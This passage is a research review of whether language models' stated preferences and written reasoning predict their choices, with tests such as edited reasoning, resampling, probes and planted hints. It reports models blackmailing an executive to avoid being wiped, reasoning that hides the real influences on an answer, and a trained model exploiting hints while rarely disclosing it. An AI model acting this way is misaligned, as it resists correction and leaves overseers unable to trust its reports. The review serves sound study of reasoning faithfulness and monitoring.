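The behaviour discussed so far has been advice or a choice in a short scenario. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) looked at games in which a model's payoff also depended on what a partner did. They studied generosity and concern for the environment, not attitudes to risk, but they also examined whether preferences measured in standard choice tests predict what a model does elsewhere.

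They gave three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, 15 choice tests and three games. In one game, players decided how much to contribute to a common fund. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid a possible loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could run out. The researchers described each model's preferences with the formula

θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E,

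where *X* is the model's own payoff, *Y* the partner's payoff and *E* the effect on the environment. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env measure how much the model cares about money, inequality and the environment. The weight θ_a measures how it divides its concern for money between itself and its partner. The formula came with a model of imperfect decision-making, so that a planning mistake would not automatically look like selfishness.

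In the choice tests, all three models weighted their own payoff and their partner's about equally, with θ_a, the weight on the partner's payoff, around 0.5. In every game, θ_a was close to zero. Suppose that contributing a token lowers the model's payoff by 0.5 tokens overall and raises its partner's by 1. Ignoring the other terms, the contribution is worth 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 when θ_a is 0.5, so the model should contribute. When θ_a is zero, the contribution is worth −0.5, so the model should keep the token. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the choice tests.

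The gap persisted in the final round, where predictions based on the choice tests underestimated how much the models earned for themselves. Trouble with planning ahead can't explain this, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. Abels and colleagues also gave the models written instructions about what to value, then used the models' choices in one game to predict their choices in the next. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model would follow its instructions perfectly.

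However, each game had only one description, and the partners followed fixed rules that the models could read. The word "game" or the mention of tokens may have led the models to assume that the aim was to earn as much as possible. In that case, the results would be similar across games partly because the descriptions shared this cue, and a model managing a real shared budget might behave differently.

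### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, put more effort into bringing about outcomes they consistently ranked higher. They first asked each model to choose between two outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality or 60 giant pandas. The rankings they inferred from these choices correctly predicted 94% of new choices on average.

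The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models judged which of two entries was better, without seeing the outcomes.

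| Comparison | How often the first version won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort vs no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no clear difference to the quality of the models' entries (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The instruction to make an effort did work, so the models could do better and the judges could detect it. The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so they were not simply ignoring the stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman found no benefit from letting models reason first, though they checked this only for essays. They did not test the newest frontier models.

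Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choice tests do not identify "desires" that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. That conclusion is reasonable for effort on writing tasks, but a preference can matter without affecting effort. A model that ranks one charity above another might send it more money when given a budget, even if it writes equally good appeals for both. Consistent with this, Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

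### When models are trained to take risks

Models' self-descriptions look more reliable when researchers have trained the risk attitude into them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. When they asked one such model how it tended to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

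Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained the model on examples that favoured options such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. They then asked it, among other things, whether it preferred risk or safety and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). All of its answers matched the trained behaviour.

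This shows that training on choices can change self-descriptions, but it is weaker evidence that the model observes its own behaviour. Training might make the model favour anything associated with risk, including the word "risk" in a question. Consistent with this explanation, Bozoukov and colleagues produced the same self-descriptions without the training by adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The pattern was also specific to risk, and had little effect when applied to a model answering questions about whether it wrote insecure code.

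Later work by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain by word association. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each feature of the options. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Self-reports can also change with behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models trained to behave harmfully described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training corrected them.

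Results differ for ordinary models because nobody has trained them toward one consistent attitude to risk. In people, more self-control goes with less risk-taking, but *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported self-control had little or no relationship to the risks they took.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* examined the internal activity of four small open models to look for a reason why their self-reports and behaviour might differ. The researchers added fixed patterns to this activity while the models answered questionnaires or played two games. In the games, the models turned over cards or pumped up a balloon for a growing reward that they could lose. Patterns based on descriptions of risk-taking or adventurous people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but never clearly changed behaviour. Patterns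 based on the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but had only weak effects on the questionnaire answers.

This seems to conflict with the training experiments, in which learning to make risky choices changed self-descriptions. A likely reason is that the patterns taken from the games were too narrow. Each kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so it may have represented little more than "turn over more cards". Bozoukov and colleagues trained models on choices between risky and safe options, and asked them about almost exactly that. Neither they nor the later studies of risk-trained models appear to have checked whether such a model would also give riskier advice about a career or a medical decision.

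### Matching the test to the decision

Anyone relying on a model's statements about risk should test them against the kind of behaviour they are supposed to predict. A company that wants advice on sales leads, for example, should collect a few dozen realistic leads with different costs and chances of success, and see which ones the model recommends pursuing. If it also gives the model a questionnaire about risk, it can learn whether the answers predict those recommendations well enough to replace some of the testing of the next version. It should check this on models from several developers, because a pattern found only by comparing Claude with GPT may simply reflect the two developers' different styles.

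A test that measures a model's advice well may still measure its actions poorly. None of these studies gave models the same decisions both as an adviser and as an agent able to carry them out. That comparison would be simple to run. With 40 decisions and ten separate calls for each version, it would take 800 calls per model. The adviser version would ask whether the user should spend $5,000 pursuing an uncertain lead, and the agent version would give the model the budget and a tool for spending it. Both versions should have the same odds, stakes and stated goal, and the budget should be simulated so that mistakes lose no real money. If the agent takes many more risks than the adviser recommends, the model's cautious advice is not a reason to trust it to spend money.

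## Changing the written reasoning to see whether the choice changes

Even if a model's choices always match its calculations, it might have taken the same bets whatever numbers it wrote. To find out, a tester has to change the written reasoning, keep the question the same, and see whether the choice changes.

This test requires access to the original reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic withhold for their commercial models. Most of the experiments below used models with public weights, including two from OpenAI. With any model, a tester can paste an altered calculation into the question, but that only shows whether the model follows a calculation someone else supplied.

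### Four ways to edit the text

Most current tests build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). The researchers gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a chat model with 175 billion parameters. Its reasoning averaged only four sentences, and they edited it in four ways.

| Test | Procedure | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
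|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the reasoning after a given sentence and ask for the answer at once | The missing text mattered | The model did not need the missing text |
| Inserted error | Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue | The answer can depend on that sentence | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
| Filler | Replace all the reasoning with "..." | The words mattered | The model did not need the words |
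| Paraphrase | Have another model reword the beginning, then let the original model continue | The exact wording mattered | The meaning was enough, or the text had no effect |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of science questions. Inserting errors into the reasoning produced a similar ranking of the tasks. Filler text did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning did not come simply from extra computation. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the exact wording probably did not carry hidden information that the model used.

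Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model relied on its reasoning less than a 13-billion-parameter model did. In a separate addition test, models relied on their reasoning less when the sums were easier. These models are very old, but the pattern makes sense, since a model needs written steps less if it can answer without them.

On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet it changed the answers more often than on any other task except algebra. Reasoning can therefore influence answers without improving them, which matters for bets because they often have no correct answer.

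Truncation can mislead because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model picks the P-bet on 95% of runs whatever it writes, its truncated and full answers will agree about 90% of the time by chance. The tester should compare the share of P-bet choices with and without the reasoning, and look at pairs of bets where the model doesn't always choose the same one.

Replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a page of dots, may change the choice just because such text is rare in training data. A paraphrase can accidentally drop a qualification such as "since I can only play once", which changes the argument as well as the wording.

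Removing the reasoning and replacing it with wrong reasoning also test different things. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried both on five small models. When the task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers, so the models mostly didn't need it. But replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half the answers for every model. So an edit that changes a choice shows that the text can influence the choice, but the original text may still have been unnecessary.

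### Writing $12 instead of $8

A tester can easily insert an error into a model's reasoning about the usual two bets. Suppose the model writes that the P-bet is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8 and the D-bet 0.2 × $40 = $8. The tester stops it there, changes the second result to $12, and has the model continue from the edited text to a choice 100 times. The tester also runs 100 continuations from the unedited text. If the model picks the D-bet 30 times after the original text and 75 times after the edited text, the written figure clearly influenced the choice.

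Changing the D-bet's value to $4 should move choices the other way. Raising the P-bet's value to $12 would be a poor alternative, because a bet with a top prize of $10 can't be worth $12, and the model would probably detect the error.

If the choice doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because someone with square-root utility would take the P-bet even if the D-bet really were worth $12 on average. The tester should also offer a D-bet with a true expected value of $12, paying $60 with probability 0.2. If the model still prefers the P-bet, the inserted error had little chance of changing its choice. Telling the model to choose by expected value avoids this problem, but then the test is no longer about the model's own attitude to risk.

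The size of the shift should also depend on the model. In choices between gambles and sure amounts, Marks and Vollberg found that GPT-5 nano took the gamble 14% of the time when the expected values were equal and 99.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 57% and 83%. If both models used the $12 figure in choosing, GPT-5 nano's choices should shift much more than GPT-4o mini's.

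| After the edit, the model writes | It chooses | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "The D-bet is worth more, so I'll take it" | D-bet | The figure influenced the choice, if this happens more often than without the edit |
| "The D-bet is worth more, but I prefer the safer one" | P-bet | Risk aversion can explain the choice |
| "The D-bet is worth more, so I'll take it" | P-bet | The choice contradicts the conclusion, perhaps because the model silently corrected the error |
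| "Wait, 0.2 × $40 is $8" | Either | The model noticed the error, so this run can't show the effect of a wrong figure |

A model may correct an error without showing the correction in its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models on school mathematics problems. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, their final answer was correct even though their reasoning ended with a wrong result. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%.

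Phan and colleagues think the models detected the error internally, though a tester who looked only at final answers might conclude that the models had ignored their reasoning. Silent recovery also occurred on newly written problems, so memorized answers can't fully explain it. When the models made their own mistakes, they recovered silently in at most 1.9% of cases. A model's response to a planted error may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles its own mistakes.

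To check for silent correction with the bets, a tester can copy the conversation just before the choice and, in the copy, ask the model for the D-bet's expected value. If the model answers $8, it has probably recalculated. If it answers $12 but usually takes the P-bet in the original conversation, either it is risk-averse or something other than the calculation determines its choice. The $60 version helps distinguish these two explanations. The write-up should report open corrections separately, because omitting them without saying so would make the model look more dependent on its calculation than it is.

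### Letting the model write its own replacement

An edited sentence may also fail to change the choice because the model would never have written that sentence itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a scenario in which a company plans to wipe an AI system, which discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail.

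The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from another context had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The handwritten sentences often changed the plan in the text immediately around them, but the models tended to ignore or overwrite them. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

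Resampling measures how much a sentence in a model's reasoning influences its final choice. The tester goes back to the start of the sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the final choices with those that follow the original sentence. Suppose a model writes "I can only play once, so I want the likelier payoff" and then picks the P-bet, the bet more likely to pay out, in 80 of 100 continuations. If it picks the P-bet in 78 of 100 continuations that start with a different thought, the stated reason barely affects the choice. If it does so in only 40, the reason has a large effect.

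Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this method to 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, generating 100 continuations per sentence. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced an answer after each sentence, the calculations seemed to matter most. The two methods disagree because a plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable. If a model writes "I'll compare the expected values" and has to answer immediately, its answer may be no different, because it hasn't calculated anything yet. But if that sentence leads it to calculate and then take the better bet, resampling will show that the plan mattered. A tester who only forces early answers would wrongly credit the calculation alone.

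Resampling can also mislead, because a model may repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. They found that statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence", disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. The effect was about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. A shift from 50% to 53% in a choice between two options gives about 0.002. The researchers caution that a motive could still influence a model without depending on these sentences.

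For bets, resampling works best on sentences about how to choose. It is much less useful for the $12 error, because a current model would almost never write 0.2 × $40 = $12 by itself. The tester has to insert that sentence by hand, and the result may understate how much the model relies on its arithmetic.

### When the answer stops changing

Cutting a model's reasoning off at successive points can show when its answer stops changing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. When the task was to select a software tool from a list, the answer almost never changed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often switched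 to a stable answer in a single step, and that stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

Question difficulty explains some of the variation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from partial reasoning: forced answers, a probe trained on the model's internal activity, and a second language model that read the text. On exam questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. The difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the second model's was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast.

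A model whose answer settles early may still use the rest of its reasoning to check that answer. Suppose a model would pick the D-bet from the start, then calculates the expected values and finds no reason to switch. Its forced answer never changes, but it might have changed if the calculation had come out differently. Inserting an error into the calculation would test this.

Two studies seem to disagree about when models settle on a choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on finding its way through a small grid with walls and a locked door. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, after six changes on average. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the Prisoner's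 Dilemma, a game in which each player decides whether to cooperate with the other. There, the typical choice settled only after 98% of the reasoning.

The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also defined settling on a move differently. Okcu and colleagues recorded when the most likely move stopped changing, whereas Chaipat and colleagues appear to have recorded when that move's probability reached its final value. If a model's probability of cooperating rises from 70% to 95% in its last few sentences, it settled early by the first definition and late by the second. A study of bets should report both measures.

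Both studies provide evidence that the written reasoning affected the choice. When Okcu and colleagues replaced a model's partial reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its forced move matched the transplanted text. Chaipat and colleagues found that reasoning could also make a decision worse. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, the model sometimes finished its reasoning with the wrong idea of the opponent's strategy, and in 94.6% of those rounds it had identified the strategy correctly earlier.

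### Reading the choice before the reasoning

Researchers can also use a probe to look for the answer before the model has written anything. Cox and colleagues trained probes on activity at the last token of the prompt. They measured how often the probe scored a case where the model would answer "yes" higher than one where it would answer "no", which would happen half the time by chance. This rate was above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

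A probe can score high even if the model hasn't decided. If a model usually picks the D-bet when its prize is very large, a probe could predict the choice just by detecting the size of the prize. Repeating the same prompt is a simple check. The activity before the first word is essentially identical on every run, so if the model picks the P-bet on 60% of runs, it has a tendency at that point but no settled choice, and no probe can tell which runs will end in the P-bet.

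Probe results can be misleading in a similar way during the reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next option the model was about to name. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option, the probes identified that option 97% of the time and the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. This doesn't happen in every case. With a different model, task and kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next option. But a probe that detects "P-bet" in a model's activity may be detecting only that the model is about to write the word.

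Researchers can also change the model's internal activity, which is called steering. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the direction the probe had found reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new decision in its reasoning. When Cox and colleagues steered a model toward calling a sentence about sports plausible, it likewise supported its answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

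These results show that written reasoning can adapt to a decision that something else pushed the model toward. They are weaker evidence that the model had already decided before it started writing. Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote, so the steering could have affected the answer partly through the text. Steering also changed few answers when they tried it on a reasoning model.

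### Where bets fall

Models seem to need written reasoning much more when they have to combine several steps than when they can answer directly. The usual bets probably require little of it, because a current model hardly needs to write out 0.2 × $40. Both bets also have an expected value of $8, so the arithmetic alone can't determine the choice. A model that picks the P-bet must be using something else, such as a preference for likely payoffs, and it may have that preference before it starts writing.

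For other bets, the model's choice should depend more on its written reasoning. A 37% chance of $18.40 and a 61% chance of $11.15 have expected values of $6.81 and $6.80, which are hard to calculate in one step. Choosing from a list of past payoffs is harder still, which may be why estimating the payoffs first helped so much in the slot-machine experiment described earlier. But hard arithmetic makes the written reasoning necessary only if the model chooses by expected value. It could instead always take the likelier payoff, which doesn't require calculating expected values.

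Few of these tests have reached risky choices at all.

| Test | Nearest use on decisions | Use on simple bets |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Prisoner's Dilemma, grid world, tool selection | None known |
| Inserted or replaced reasoning | Grid world | None known |
| Filler and paraphrase | None known | None known |
| Resampling | Blackmail scenario | None known |
| Steering internal activity | Tool selection | Yes, but without written reasoning |

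The one exception in the table is *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, which told the models not to explain their reasoning, so it can't show what part the reasoning would have played. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated models' attitudes to risk from the scores they gave each possible answer, and describes whether those attitudes persist when a model deliberates as an open question. Huang and colleagues had models calculate an expected value before bidding in the St. Petersburg game, which added a calculation rather than changing an existing one.

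Changing the reasoning indirectly, through the prompt, is a poor substitute for editing it. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. Giving the models a risk-averse persona made them mention risk 70 percentage points more often and made their bids less accurate by $1.51. The persona could have changed the bids directly rather than through the added talk of risk. Across the study's prompts, changes in what the models wrote did not track changes in what they bid.

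A direct test on bets would need only a model with public weights. For each of 14 simple pairs and 14 awkward ones, the tester could make three versions of the written reasoning, with the D-bet's expected value raised, lowered or left unchanged. Generating 20 continuations of each version would take 1,680 calls, and another 560 would ask for a choice with no reasoning. If the model relies on its calculations only when it needs them, the edits should shift its choices much more on the awkward pairs. If the edits don't shift its choices on either kind of pair, and the model accepts the altered figures when asked, its calculations probably don't determine which bet it chooses.

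## Looking for influences that the reasoning leaves out

To find influences that a model's reasoning leaves out, a tester changes something in the question, sees whether the choice changes, and checks whether the reasoning mentions what was altered. Editing the written reasoning can show that the text affects the choice, but it can't reveal an influence the text never mentions, such as a model picking the D-bet because the user seems to want it.

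### Three changes to one pair of bets

Suppose a tester offers a model the usual two bets 400 times, with the P-bet first, the payoffs in dollars and no sign of what the user wants. The model picks the D-bet ($40 with probability 0.2) 30% of the time. The tester then writes three new versions of the prompt, each with one change, and runs each version 400 times.

| Change | Picks the D-bet | Picks the D-bet and cites the change | Minimum share of choices moved silently |
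|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | – |
| D-bet comes first | 38% | 0% | 8% |
| Payoffs in cents | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| User is leaning toward the D-bet | 55% | 11% | 14% |

The tester can't identify the individual choices that moved, because the model would have picked the D-bet on some of these runs anyway. But the totals set a minimum. The user's hint raised the D-bet's share by 25 points, so it must have changed at least 25% of the choices. In 11% of runs, the model picked the D-bet and gave the user's leaning as a reason. Even if the hint caused every one of those choices, it changed at least another 14% without acknowledgement. In general, the minimum is

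share picking the D-bet without citing the change − share picking it in the original version,

which here is 44% − 30% = 14%. With 400 runs per version, the standard error is a little over three points, so the 3% for payoffs in cents could easily be chance. If a change makes the P-bet more popular, the tester does the same sum for the P-bet.

A user's leaning can be a good reason to recommend the D-bet, since it reveals something about their appetite for risk. In that case, the model's only fault is leaving the leaning out of its stated reasoning. The order of the bets and the unit of currency are never good reasons, so a model that cited them would be honest but unreliable.

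The tester also has to decide what counts as citing a change. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as cited only if the reasoning states a decision to act on the user's preference. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) counts any use of the factor as a justification, and also any remark that the factor is irrelevant. If a model writes "the user's leaning shouldn't matter" and then follows that leaning, it has cited the influence by the second standard but not by the first.

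### What models admit about planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biases to prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert had suggested. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space can't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, but its reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

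In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as did a second automated system that searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

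| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

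The professor's opinion is the hint most like a user's favourite bet, and the two judges disagreed about it most. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude, the judge instructed to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found that it did only about half the time, so a rate of "acknowledgement" is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to count it.

Judged by Claude, the models' overall rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but they don't show that newer models are more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient.

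Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer only 28.6%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression, although a short answer may simply omit most of the reasoning. Someone who can read only the final answer will miss most mentions of the hint.

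Hint tests become less informative when models stop taking the hints. If a model ignores a hint, the test can't show whether it would have acknowledged following it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful.

Gema and colleagues used subtler hints. They gave 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions on topics such as politics and ethics, along with signs of what the user preferred. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, such as emails. Some versions stated the preference in a summary, and others left the model to infer it. All 15 models stated a decision to follow the preference more often when it was explicit, and more often when it came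 from the user's message. The share of all answers that followed the preference without stating that decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

However, the share of matching answers that don't mention the cue may overstate how often models hide its influence. Every scenario came with two opposite preferences, so a model that ignored the cue would still match it some of the time. Gema and colleagues left out cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the models paid less attention to emails than to the user, more of the matches from emails would be coincidences, with no influence for the model to report. Still, the result is a warning for anyone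 whose assistant reads their emails before advising them on a risky investment.

### Influences that nobody planted

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for unmentioned influences. A language model read a sample of hiring, loan and university applications and proposed features that might affect decisions. The system then wrote two versions of each application, with and without the feature, and compared the tested model's decisions. To separate real effects from random variation, it used McNemar's test, which ignores applications with the same outcome in both versions and compares how many decisions flipped in each direction. A feature counted as an unmentioned influence if the effect was significant and the tested model cited the feature in no more than 30% of the flips.

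In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 2,500 loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt a serious concern in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other. A model choosing between bets could do the same, calling a 20% chance "too slim" when the D-bet comes second and "worth the upside" when it comes first.

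The 12.4% figure probably understates Claude's candor. The 3.7-point effect is a net difference of about 93 applications, but the reported p-value implies roughly 350 flips in total. Many flips were therefore probably due to chance, and Claude had no reason to mention religion in those. If religion caused all of the roughly 43 flips in which Claude cited it, Claude acknowledged nearly half of the net effect. Claude would still have failed to mention religion in at least 50 flips that religion caused, so the finding holds, but the rate of acknowledgement among all flips is a poor measure of honesty.

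### Choices that don't need the reasoning

Some researchers think we can learn little from these results about the cases that matter most. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning can be informative enough for monitoring without containing every influence. It treats the text as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. A model can copy a professor's answer without using the scratchpad, so it doesn't have to write the hint down.

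*Unspoken Hints* compared plain answers with equations that a model had to solve to get the answer. Models often used the plain answers without mentioning them but frequently referred to the equations. This fits the scratchpad view, though a model that writes out an equation in order to solve it isn't necessarily being candid.

This reply gives little reassurance about bets, because a model can side with the user or pick the first option without calculating anything. Even when a model needs its reasoning, a hint can influence what it writes. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can bias many small decisions about what to write next, while each step still looks plausible. For example, a hint might lead a model comparing two bets to dwell on the D-bet's prize, and its written argument would then favor the D-bet without mentioning the hint.

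The reasoning in such a case is incomplete, but it still affects the choice. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. In their replication on three small models, at least 80% of the hint-driven answers came with reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Yet when they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and the highest rate was 60%.

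Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to the same question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 answers mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in hidden data or visual markers, more samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava therefore think many of the omissions come from models shortening their reasoning, not from dishonesty. That may be true, but a user normally sees only one answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the opposing side in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They advise against relying on written reasoning as an explanation without further checks, but still support using it for monitoring.

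### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

Hints test one influence at a time. A tester can instead collect many choices, estimate how much weight the model gave to each feature of the options, and compare those estimates with the model's account of its choices.

For bets, the tester can build on the earlier formula that values a bet at probability × prize^θ. Let *p* and *x* be the probability and prize of each bet. The model's choices might follow

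logit Pr(P-bet) = β × [ln(*p*_P / *p*_D) − θ × ln(*x*_D / *x*_P)],

where θ is the weight on the prize and β measures how reliably the model picks the bet it values more. In the usual pair, both ratios are 4. With θ = 0.5 and β = 2, the model picks the P-bet 80% of the time. But θ = 0.75 and β = 4 also give 80%, so this pair can't separate the two. The same is true of any set of pairs with equal expected values, because the two ratios are then always the same. To fit θ, the tester needs pairs with unequal expected values.

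To get a stated weight, the tester can ask how low the P-bet's chance of winning could go, if its prize doubled, before the bet was no better than the original. The answer should be about 57% if θ is 0.5 and 40% if θ is 1. But this question is also a kind of valuation, so a mismatch might be a failure of procedure invariance rather than self-knowledge.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the attribute that models said mattered most in a choice with an estimate of which attribute influenced it most. Four models chose between drugs, policies and software, with and without reasoning. Each option had a low, medium or high level of each of four attributes, such as safety and durability. A formula fitted to the models' choices on 400 problems predicted 80.4% of their choices on 100 new ones. The attribute the models named matched the one with the most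 influence in the formula 61.0% of the time.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. The formula's top attribute always favours the option the formula predicts, so when that prediction is wrong, a model that names a reason for its actual choice can't match the top attribute. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the models named the top attribute in about 76% of those cases. Close calls between attributes also contribute to the gap. When Freedman and Toni based the top attribute on the actual choice, disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

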